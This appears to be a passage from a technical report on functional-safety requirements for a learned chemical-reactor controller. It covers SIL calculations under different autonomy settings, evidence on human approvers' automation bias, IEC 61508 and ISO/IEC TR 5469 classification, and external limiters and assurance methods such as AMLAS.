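Doubling the demand rate halves the permitted PFD. The PFH calculation does not use the demand rate. It assumes that every dangerous failure of the SIF leads to a hazardous event, so dangerous failures may occur no more often than the tolerable frequency of that event.

Lundteigen and colleagues apply both methods to a flare drum, a vessel that collects gas from parts of a plant that need to release pressure. At a set pressure, a SIF opens a valve to let the gas flow on and burn. If the SIF fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable frequency is one event in 10,000 years, and their results imply that the mechanical device fails one time in 100. At 2 demands a year, the SIF needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. At 10 a year it needs 0.001, still just within SIL 2, and at 20 a year it needs 0.0005, which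 is SIL 3. Their drum has only 2 to 5 demands a year, and they added the higher rates to show the effect of demand rate. The PFH requirement is about 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> an hour, or SIL 1, at every rate.

### The reactor with and without the approver

Suppose the reactor controller proposes two hazardous actions a year, such as a high feed rate into a cold vessel, and the approver stops nine in ten. Suppose also that the plant would tolerate one such action getting past the SIF every 1,000 years. The relief valve gets no credit because the tolerable frequency is for events that reach it. These numbers are invented, and the rate of hazardous proposals would be hard to establish for a learned component.

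With approval, 0.2 hazardous actions a year reach the process. The required PFD is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, so the plant needs a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode. Under "act alone", the full two a year reach it. The required PFD falls to 0.001 / 2 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The function is now in high-demand mode, so the plant may use the PFH method instead. Dividing the tolerable frequency of 0.001 a year by 8,760 hours gives 1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> an hour, which is SIL 2.

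| | Act after approval | Act alone, PFD method | Act alone, PFH method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mode of operation | Low-demand | High-demand | High-demand |
| Target | PFD 0.005 | PFD 0.0005 | PFH 1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Faults the hardware must tolerate | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row comes from a separate rule in IEC 61511 on hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults that the hardware must survive. A SIL 2 function in low-demand mode needs no fault tolerance, so a single sensor and a single valve can be enough. SIL 2 in high-demand mode and SIL 3 in every mode require a tolerance of one fault. Whichever method the plant chooses for "act alone", the SIF must therefore still work if one valve sticks. The plant would have to add a second shut-off valve and a second temperature sensor, and probably replace the logic too. The site engineer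 can change the menu setting in seconds, but fitting a valve into the feed line usually means stopping the reactor.

If the plant changes the setting but keeps the old SIF, two demands a year at a PFD of 0.005 give 0.01 events a year, or one a century. That is ten times the rate the plant was prepared to tolerate.

### Why the two methods disagree

*SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, a conference paper by King of ABB Consulting, shows that the PFD method overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. In King's example, a SIF fails dangerously once in 25 years and the plant tests it once a year. On average, a failure happens midway between tests, so the SIF is out of action for half a year in every 25, and its PFD is 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the method gives 0.002 hazardous events a year, which is reasonable. With 100 demands a year, it gives two events a year, although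 the SIF fails only once in 25 years, because it counts every demand during the outage as a separate accident. In reality, the first accident would reveal the fault, and the plant would either repair the SIF or be too badly damaged to keep running.

For a SIF with a single chain of sensor, logic and valve, King uses a formula that avoids this error:

*H = λ(1 − e<sup>−DT/2</sup>)*

Here *H* is the frequency of hazardous events, *λ* the rate at which the SIF fails dangerously, *D* the demand rate and *T* the time between tests. When demands are rare, the formula reduces to *D* multiplied by *λT/2*, which is the PFD method. When demands are frequent, the exponential term approaches zero and *H* approaches *λ*, which is the PFH method.

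For the reactor, with yearly tests and two demands a year, the two methods differ mainly in the SIL they assign. A PFD of 0.0005 means that *λT/2* is 0.0005, so the SIF may fail dangerously once in 1,000 years, and the PFH method allows the same rate. King's formula, which is more exact than either, would allow one failure in about 630 years. The SILs differ because each PFH range is the PFD range for the same SIL divided by 10,000 hours, so the two methods give the same level only when demands come once in 10,000 hours, or about 0.9 times a year. At two demands a year, the PFD method is stricter by slightly more than a factor of two, which here is enough to move the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

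The gap widens as demands become more frequent. King describes another flare drum, on an oil and gas project, where the operations team expected about 22 demands a year. The PFH method gave SIL 1 and the PFD method gave SIL 2. King considers the SIL 2 result a mistake that makes a plant buy a more expensive function than it needs. Lundteigen and colleagues are more cautious, since the standard permits both methods. Many engineers will have little experience of choosing between them. Of the 273 SIFs in five sets for which King collected figures, only 8 were in high-demand mode.

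King's argument is sound, but at the reactor the lower label could mislead. A manager who sees SIL 2 for both "act after approval" and "act alone" might conclude that the existing SIF is sufficient. With yearly tests, however, the SIF may fail once in 100 years under approval, but only once in 1,000 years under "act alone". Both requirements fall within SIL 2 because the first is measured by PFD and the second by PFH.

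Testing the old SIF more often would not be a practical way to close this gap. Lundteigen and colleagues use invented but realistic failure rates for a single chain, which add up to 4.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> an hour, or one dangerous failure in 28 years. This chain would meet the reactor's target under approval if the plant tested it about every 100 days. Under "act alone", it would need a test every ten days by the PFD method. By the PFH method, it fails 36 times as often as the target allows, and more testing cannot change that because the formula for a single chain does not include the test interval. Lundteigen and colleagues consider testing many times a year unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment. They suggest giving plants some credit for real demands to which the SIF responded correctly.

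A second chain helps only to the extent that the two fail independently. To meet the PFH target with these failure rates, no more than about 3% of each chain's failures can come from faults that disable both chains at once, such as a blocked pipe shared by both sensors. That limit is hard to meet with two valves of the same make on the same feed line.

### Limits on what the control system can claim

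IEC 61511 restricts a supplier's ability to avoid all this by claiming that its controller makes a hazardous move only once in 50 years. The 2003 edition, available free as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), covers basic process control systems that do not conform to the standard and whose failures place demands on a protection layer. Nobody may assume a dangerous failure rate below 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour for such a system, which is about 0.09 a year, or one failure in 11 years.

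The limit still applies. The set of standards that IEC (2026) sells contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. Ed Marszal, president of the American safety consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing contributor to the ISA 84 committee on safety instrumented systems, reads out the clause with the same number in a Kenexis podcast. He concedes that the limit is pessimistic, since at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year. The argument for it is that people can often change an ordinary control system without the formal review that a safety system requires, and these changes cause failures too. A plant that wants to claim a lower rate has to design and maintain the controller as a SIL 1 safety controller.

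The clause does not mention learned controllers, but it would be odd to trust one more than the BPCS that carries out its commands. Even at the lowest failure rate the clause permits, the reactor would have 0.09 demands a year under "act alone" and need a PFD of about 0.011, which is SIL 1. However good its test results are, the supplier therefore cannot justify leaving out the SIF unless it builds the controller to the safety standard, which may not be possible for a learned component.

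A second limit applies when the BPCS acts as protection. The 2003 text requires its risk reduction factor to be below 10. The preview of the current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), lists expanded requirements for this use among the changes. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal reads the new wording as "less than or equal to 10". A factor of 10 means stopping nine in ten, so what the reactor example assumes of the approver is at the limit of what the current edition allows.

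An automatic action by the BPCS could replace the human approver. Marszal describes a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which can melt and burst if the flow through them fails. Before the SIF shuts the furnace down, the BPCS turns the burner to its lowest flame, which often makes a shutdown unnecessary. At the reactor, the BPCS could cut the feed to a minimum whenever the vessel was too cold for the reaction to keep up, regardless of the controller's setpoint. If that stopped nine in ten hazardous actions, demands on the SIF would fall back to 0.2 a year, and the requirement would return to SIL 2 in low-demand mode.

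To claim that credit, the plant would have to document and test the new function, control changes to it and show that it does not depend on whatever caused the hazardous action. If the controller and the check shared a temperature sensor that read too high, both could act on the wrong temperature, so the check needs its own sensor. The standard also limits how many roles the BPCS can have in one accident scenario. Marszal gives the limit as two, counting the original failure if the BPCS causes it. A plant that relied on the BPCS for the feed check, for a high-temperature alarm and for carrying out the controller's commands could therefore exceed that limit.

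### Where nine in ten comes from

Safety studies commonly use the same figure for people. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) gives 0.9 as the typical reliability of an operator's response to an alarm. This figure is a convention, and plants rarely measure the actual reliability. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, complains that plants often claim it "without any real justification" in layer of protection analyses, the studies in which they add up their safeguards.

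Atkinson also tested the one established questionnaire for measuring how useful operators find their alarms. Qualified operators went through scripted faults on a realistic simulator, 13 in one exercise and 6 in another, and rated each alarm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their agreement was 0.18 and 0.20, well below the 0.67 required for tentative conclusions. If experienced operators can't agree on whether an alarm calls for action, a single figure for how reliably they act on alarms looks doubtful.

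According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a person counts as a protection layer only if they are independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, capable of doing the job and kept in practice, and if someone has validated their failure probability. The operator who approves proposals at the reactor has trouble meeting the independence condition, because the screen shows the same temperatures and flows that the controller used. If a sensor is wrong, the proposal will still look sensible to the operator.

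An operator who accepted a proposal ten minutes ago is likely to look elsewhere for the cause of a high-temperature alarm. This weakens the case for counting the operator twice, once for rejecting bad proposals and again for responding to the alarm. The case for crediting the alarm response is slightly better under "act alone", because the operator has not approved the action beforehand.

### How well operators respond to alarms

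*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setting close to the example. The analysis covered 87 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups with different kinds of support. Each participant faced an easy, a medium and a hard fault. In the hard one, a temperature control failed, alarms flooded the screen, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The table gives the probabilities of success from the study's main statistical model.

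| Support | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| The same plus AI advice | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

A value of 0.9 is too pessimistic for the easy fault and about right for the medium one if the operator has good support. No group came close to 0.9 for the overheating reactor, and a second model that fits the data slightly less well gives estimates between 0.31 and 0.45 for all four groups. The participants were novices, and experienced operators would presumably do better. But the novices' results ranged from 0.22 to 0.99, so an average over all faults would be a poor guide to the one that could burst the vessel.

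Experienced operators can still be overwhelmed when many alarms go off at once. Atkinson recalls the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform, which killed 11 people. The equipment worked, and multiple alarms indicated a massive inrush of gas, but the operator on duty, who had 18 months' experience, was overwhelmed and never sounded the general alarm.

### How well people check automated advice

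Approving a proposal differs from responding to an alarm because no signal warns the reviewer of a problem, and the system has just recommended the action. Most controlled experiments on this kind of checking come from other fields, above all medicine.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by much less, 4.8 percentage points overall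 and 9.6 among students.

Experts also miss errors when checking is their only task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Human approval stops an error only if the operator also rejects the proposal, and the experts did not always act on the errors they caught. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

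*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person supervised a team of AI agents running laboratory measurements. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the specialised agents. These shares are low partly because the agents caught many of their own errors first. The errors the person noticed often took scientific judgement to recognise, for instance that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. An approver at the reactor may likewise be useful mainly for knowing things that no sensor records, such as how the cooling pump sounds.

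Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display for checking AI agents' work made people faster and more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Some evidence is more favorable to human approvers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online participants, who had little reason to care about the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate at which people abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US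 military academy. Reactor operators are experts with a strong interest in running the reactor safely, so the pessimistic figures probably don't fully apply to them.

The operator's task, however, is harder than these numbers suggest, because hazardous proposals are so rare. The controller makes 52,560 proposals a year, and two of them are hazardous. In the mammogram and teaching-video experiments, roughly a quarter to a third of the cases that tested people's checking contained an error. If four operators share the shifts equally, each will see a hazardous proposal about once every two years, after more than 26,000 harmless ones. An operator as suspicious as the *EduPanel* experts would also reject about 14 good proposals a day, and the production manager would soon question those rejections.

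The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. A plant that lets the operator accept a suggestion with one key but asks for a written reason for every rejection would discourage the corrections its safety case relies on. For the same reason, "advise" may be somewhat safer than "act after approval", because the operator has to type in the setpoints and doing nothing takes the least effort.

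### Taking over after hours of watching

Under "act alone", the operator can still switch the controller off. Whether the plant should count on this depends on how well people step in after a long time with nothing to do. There is little direct evidence on this for process plants. Amazu and colleagues did their research partly because operators who have been out of the loop suddenly become critical when automation fails. But their experiment does not test how well such operators respond, because the fault began one minute into each session, when participants were alert and knew that something was about to go wrong. An operator in the ninth hour of a quiet night shift would probably do worse.

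According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that the automated system did not flag. This is the relevant failure here because a controller that makes a hazardous move has usually not detected the hazard.

In the best-known case from road vehicles, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The driver had little to do except watch the road and intervene, and US investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. One crash is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a reactor operator may have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds. But the extra time helps only if something makes the operator look. Any credit claimed for the operator under "act alone" should therefore rest on a specific alarm, with a tested response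 and enough time to carry it out, and not on general watchfulness.

### What a weak approver does to the calculation

The plant could try to measure how often its own approvers stop hazardous proposals. Waiting for real ones would take more than 14 years, because they arrive twice a year and an approver would have to stop 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they stop at least nine in ten. Planting bad proposals in a simulator would be quicker, but operators who know they are being tested will look more carefully than usual.

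Until somebody does this, we can check how the result depends on the assumption. In the table below, the third column gives the PFD that the SIF needs under "act after approval". The fourth gives the frequency of hazardous events, still with approval switched on, if the plant trusted the figure of nine in ten and built the SIF for a PFD of 0.005.

| Approver stops | Demands a year | PFD needed | Events a year with the SIF as built | Increase in demands when approval is switched off |
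|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.2 | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.001 | 10 times |
| 3 in 4 | 0.5 | 0.002 (SIL 2) | 0.0025 | 4 times |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.001 (SIL 2) | 0.005 | 2 times |
| 1 in 4 | 1.5 | 0.0007 (SIL 3) | 0.0075 | 1.3 times |

An approver who stops half the hazardous proposals leaves the plant exactly on two boundaries, one between SIL 2 and SIL 3 and the other between low-demand and high-demand mode. If the approver stops fewer, as someone who matched the 44% in *EduPanel* would, the approval setting also needs the fault-tolerant hardware that seemed necessary only for "act alone".

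If the operator stops only one hazardous proposal in four, the plant has been running at more than seven times its tolerable frequency since it installed the controller, even with approval switched on, the setting everyone considered safe. Switching approval off would increase the demands on the SIF by only a third, which a supplier could use to argue for autonomy, but the plant's protection is already inadequate with approval on. Unless the plant has measured how often its operators stop hazardous proposals, it is prudent to give them no credit and build the SIF for two demands a year from the start. The autonomy setting would then make no difference to whether the SIF is adequate for this hazard, and any proposals the operator did stop would be extra protection.

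## What can a learned component claim under functional safety standards?

To claim credit for a controller that hardly ever makes a hazardous move, the reactor's supplier has to build it to a safety standard. For software, the main one is IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that underlies IEC 61511. It dates from a time when people wrote programs by hand, and its account of how programs fail fits trained networks badly.

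### Why software has no failure rate

A shut-off valve can stick because of wear or corrosion. Across thousands of valves, such failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Software doesn't wear out, but if a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than", the program gives the wrong answer every time the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process or procedures can remove. Installing a second copy of the program doesn't help, because both copies fail at the same moment.

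Counting failures is therefore the wrong way to give software a SIL, so IEC 61508 lists methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing it. The methods become more rigorous as the SIL rises. Developers earn SIL 3 by following the methods for that level and showing an assessor the records. The reasoning is that careful work leaves fewer mistakes, which is plausible, though nobody can say precisely how many fewer.

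### Methods that need readable code

Suppose the high-temperature SIF has a written requirement to close the feed valve if the vessel exceeds 95 °C. A programmer writes a line that compares the temperature with 95, a reviewer traces the requirement to that line, and a tester tries 94 and 96. The learned controller has no such line, only thousands of numbers that training adjusted together.

An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, goes through the software methods of IEC 61508 one by one. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The table combines entries from the annex with difficulties that the main text describes.

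| Method | What it needs | What a trained network has |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing safety requirements into the design | Separate written requirements | Training data that contain the requirements only implicitly |
| Coding rules, such as limits on pointers and recursion | Code that a person wrote | Ordinary code in the libraries, learned numbers in the model |
| Testing every statement and branch | Branches that correspond to different cases | Much the same arithmetic for every input |
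| Testing one example from each class of similar inputs | Similar inputs that get similar treatment | Outputs that a tiny change of input can sometimes alter greatly |
| Limits on the size and complexity of modules | Parts with separate jobs | Layers and connections that work together |
| Formal proof | Code small enough to analyse | Proofs for some parts, hardly ever for the whole |

Test coverage shows the problem most clearly. When testers of ordinary code reach 100% branch coverage, they have at least tried every case that the programmer distinguished. A typical network has hardly any branches, so one test run executes nearly all of its code, and the supplier could report almost complete coverage without having tested the network adequately.

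Updates are also hard to test. In conventional safety software, each risk usually has its own countermeasure, which a tester can check separately. In a network, the countermeasure may be extra training examples, such as 500 examples of cold vessels. Nobody can test their influence in isolation, and retraining may also change what the network does when a sensor drifts. Even a small correction therefore calls for testing the whole network again.

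The annex covers only elements that can already comply with existing standards, such as the libraries that do the arithmetic. Most of its entries describe the method as "applicable to AI technology elements as well", but only in that limited sense. A supplier could therefore truthfully present a certified library without showing anything about whether the network will overfeed a cold vessel.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the main functional safety standard for cars, recommended separate safety requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify, so that the standard would not disqualify them. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because an end-to-end network lacks the hierarchy of parts on which most safety techniques depend. The reactor controller goes from sensor readings to setpoints in one step, so it has no smaller parts for an assessor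 to examine.

### Classes and usage levels

One of the two ways TR 5469 classifies AI is by technology class, which depends on how far a developer can meet existing functional safety standards. In Class I, the developer can use the standards as they are. In Class II, the standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods can fill it. A simple linear model whose coefficients an engineer can check may be Class I. For a neural network, the supporting libraries can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III.

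The usage level depends on how the AI bears on the safety function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-relevant system, automated decisions possible | A network that detects pedestrians for a car |
| A2 | Inside a safety-relevant system, no automated decisions possible | Diagnostics within a safety system |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-relevant system, with the same distinction | An offline design tool |
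| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI that raises or lowers the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and without impact on it | Software that a sandbox keeps separate |

The exact wording matters for a product with an autonomy setting. Level A1 applies where "automated decision-making of the system function using AI technology is possible", and Level A2 applies where it is not.

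At Level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for every class, and the AI may continue to learn in service. At all other levels, it must stop learning before use. A Class II component at these levels needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer must assemble from existing standards and a review of the research literature. TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III components at these levels.

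André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised a draft of this scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They argue that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so a network that controls a fan can get the same level as one that controls a reactor. They also argue that the classes ignore the particular features of the technology and depend only on whether it complies with functional safety standards, even though TR 5469 was written because those standards lack AI content. Both objections seem to apply to the published version too.

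### Does the autonomy setting change the usage level?

The reactor controller is separate from the SIF, so it belongs at Level C or D. "Act alone" fits the example for Level C exactly, because it raises demands on the SIF from 0.2 to 2 a year. "Act after approval" also fits, because the operator approves some hazardous proposals, and "advise" fits if operators follow the advice. If a change in the demand rate counts as an indirect impact, all three settings are Level C.

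Some engineers read the levels differently. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe an advisory system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. If there is a leak, the system predicts how the gas will spread and shows operators a map with confidence bounds. An independent emergency shutdown acts when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig et al. place the AI at Level D because the shutdown works without it. But the AI is meant to let operators act early and avoid a shutdown. That changes the demand rate (how often the shutdown is needed), which is the example given for Level C.

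Their reading is defensible if "impact" means only interfering with the shutdown's ability to work. But by that test the reactor controller would also be Level D under "act alone", provided the SIF has its own sensor, logic and valve. Turning off human approval does not change the usage level on either reading.

The result is different if the plant uses the network as part of its protection, for example to recognise early signs of runaway. Under "advise", the network would warn the operator, who would close the feed. That looks like Level A2. Under "act alone", the same network would close the feed itself, which is Level A1.

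The choice between A1 and A2 in TR 5469 depends on whether automated decisions are *possible*. If the customer can select "act alone", they are possible whatever the current setting, so a strict assessor would assign A1 from the day of delivery. To justify A2, the plant would have to make automatic action impossible, perhaps with a key switch that interrupts the network's connection to the valve. TR 5469 does not discuss settings that a customer can change, and it presents its scheme only as an example. The strict reading is better for a safety case because it requires the supplier to address autonomous operation, which is harder to justify, before the sale.

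Even then, A1 and A2 have identical entries in the table of consequences. TR 5469 has a separate scale for the level of automation, on which "advise" would count as assistance and "act alone", with an operator ready to take over, would count as conditional automation. It treats this scale as highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for turning a higher level into stricter requirements. A supplier could therefore classify its product correctly without the result reflecting the change that multiplied the demands on the SIF by ten.

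### Requirements that are still in draft

ISO and IEC plan to turn TR 5469 into requirements through a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It began as a single document, but ISO and IEC deleted that project in May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Three parts have replaced it. Part 1, listed in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, contains the requirements. Part 2, covered in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. ISS lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and found no existing standard on the subject.

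Part 1 of TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop or verify one, and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. The reactor belongs in the last group. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, which should help with the gap that Steimers and Bömer identified. Developers will have to use Part 1 alongside the applicable functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. TS 22440 is still a draft, so for now suppliers can only claim conformity with the draft.

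Standards for road vehicles are further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the evidence developers need to argue that a vehicle with AI is safe. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 works with ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is faulty. Developers allocate some of the vehicle's safety requirements to the AI system and revise the wider safety concept if it can't meet them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a process that starts with the safety argument and the AI requirements, then moves on to data and model development.

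The distinction between faults and inadequate functions would also be useful at the reactor. A network that overfeeds a cold vessel may have no fault in the usual sense, since it does what its training led it to do. But ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles and is still changing. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for separate parts on concepts and general requirements.

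### Limiting the controller from outside

Engineers usually avoid this question by making no safety claim for the network. They put a conventional safety function around it and make the claim for that function. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) compares five ways to fit machine learning into functional safety standards, including redundant learned components, an assessed development process, proof from use and a safety monitoring mechanism. Only the monitoring mechanism leaves all the assurance at system level and requires none for the learned software.

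Fixed bounds on the setpoints can't catch a high feed rate into a cold vessel. A better limit uses the highest temperature the vessel could reach if everything in it reacted at once:

*T<sub>max</sub> = T + k·U*

Here *T* is the current temperature, *U* the mass of unreacted reagent and *k* the temperature rise that each kilogram would cause. Suppose the vessel is at 80 °C and can tolerate 130 °C, and each kilogram would add 0.5 °C. The vessel may then contain at most 100 kg of unreacted reagent. If 80 kg has already built up, and the controller feeds 100 kg an hour while only 60 kg an hour reacts, the vessel reaches that limit in half an hour.

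A SIF that responds only to high temperature would be no use here. The vessel stays at 80 °C while the reagent accumulates, and once the reaction runs away, closing the feed doesn't remove the reagent already inside. The limiting function has to estimate *U* from the amount fed and the heat the jacket has removed, and close the valve before *U* reaches 100 kg. If closing takes a minute, less than 2 kg more gets in, but the margin for error in the estimate will probably need to be much larger.

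Control engineers call the general form of this idea a barrier function. They work out a set of states from which a known conventional action can always keep the plant safe, and they design the system to intervene before the plant leaves that set. TR 5469 recommends checking that the plant can still reach a safe state after the intervention, because many processes respond slowly. It also warns that limits can be too tight. A controller that constantly runs into them ends up imitating the limiter, and the network then adds nothing.

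The limiting function for the reactor is a few lines of arithmetic that can be specified, read and tested, so the methods of IEC 61508 work for it. It needs its own sensors and valve, and it must meet the safety integrity level (SIL) that follows from the demand rate. The supplier then doesn't have to prove how the network behaves, and a change of autonomy setting matters only if it changes how often the limiting function has to act. This is the strongest position available for a product with an autonomy setting, and it would cover "act alone" from the start. It is available only if instruments can measure the hazard, the limit is known and the plant can reach a safe state in time.

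### Where an outside limit fails

Some hazards are hard to measure without another learned component. TR 5469 describes a warehouse robot whose designers keep navigation separate from safety functions such as the protective stop. But the protective stop uses a Level A1 neural network to estimate distances from camera images and detect whether something is too close, so the designers still have to show that a learned component is safe.

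In other cases, a wrong decision looks just like a right one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that reads road signs and could confuse 30 mph with 60 mph. Both are ordinary speed limits, so a range check would accept either. Atlassian's support agent poses a similar problem when it handles a request for access to an application. A conventional filter can limit how many people get access in a day, but it can't determine whether a particular employee should have it.

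Stopping can also be dangerous. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that identifies a sign correctly but locates it in the wrong place. The sign applies only to vehicles leaving at the junction, and a car that brakes sharply for it on the main carriageway could cause a crash. An insulin pump can pause safely for a while, but a long pause endangers a patient who depends on it. A limiter for these products needs to choose an action that suits the situation, which may be nearly as hard as the original task.

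A human supervisor does not reliably solve this. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car that is driving cautiously. The reactor's operator could likewise reject a lower jacket temperature that would have prevented a runaway.

Developers can also monitor the network for signs that it cannot handle its current input. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor of this kind as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262. It is hard to decide what the monitor should check. A network can report high confidence in a wrong output, so its confidence is a poor guide unless carefully calibrated. Checking that each input is within its usual range can also miss gaps in the training data. For example, the reactor's records may include thousands of cases with a cold vessel and thousands with a high feed rate,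 but none with both.

Flehmig and colleagues use both an input check and a monitor in their hydrogen system. Neither has to be perfect, because if one fails, the operators may take unnecessary action but the independent shutdown still works. Without such a shutdown, the safety claim would depend on the monitor, and any learned part of it would raise the same questions as the network it monitors.

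### Arguing that the network itself is safe

If no outside limit is good enough, the supplier has to argue directly that the learned component is safe. The best-developed method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, which Paterson and colleagues set out in six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements that it has to meet.
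2. Translate those requirements into ones for machine learning, such as how often it may miss a stop sign.
3. Specify the training and test data and justify why they are sufficient.
4. Train the model and record the decisions made along the way.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Integrate it into the real system and check that the system still meets its safety requirements.

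Each stage has a template for part of the safety case that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them. Developers often have to return to earlier stages. For instance, if verification shows that the model misses signs in fog, they may need a stricter requirement at stage 2 and more data at stage 3.

AMLAS ties every claim to the component's role, so if the reactor is changed from "act after approval" to "act alone", the supplier has to return to stage 1. TR 5469's usage levels mostly don't reflect this change.

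AMLAS covers mainly supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before delivery. Yokogawa's controllers in Saudi Arabia use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such agents as AMLAS-RL. Because the agent produces its own data by acting, stage 3 of AMLAS-RL produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification instead of the datasets that AMLAS produces.

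Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, and it must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A third requirement is ambiguously worded but seems to allow a collision in one mission in ten. These limits would be far too lax for a reactor, but they illustrate the steps.

A common way to train such an agent safely is to give it a reward to maximise and a cost to keep low. In the usual notation, training looks for the policy *π* that maximises

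*E<sub>π</sub>[total reward], subject to E<sub>π</sub>[total cost] ≤ d*

where *E* is an average over many runs and *d* is the permitted cost. For the reactor, the reward could be yield and the cost could be time above a safe temperature. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy that behaves perfectly in thousands of batches and badly in one may still satisfy it. Training with a safety constraint is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish how rare the bad batch is.

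Imrie and colleagues also observe that the more control an agent has, the more its own safety requirements coincide with those of the whole system. At the reactor, if the SIF is built for 0.2 demands a year and the operator actually stops nine in ten hazardous proposals, the controller may make two such proposals a year, or one in about 26,000. Under "act alone" with the same SIF, the limit is ten times stricter, at one in about 263,000.

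The supplier could legitimately try to support the stricter figure, because it amounts to 0.2 hazardous moves a year and IEC 61511 allows claims as low as 0.09 a year. A supplier can therefore make a modest claim for a learned controller as an ordinary control system, without a SIL. AMLAS can help organise the evidence for that claim, but a completed AMLAS argument can't replace a SIL in a safety function.

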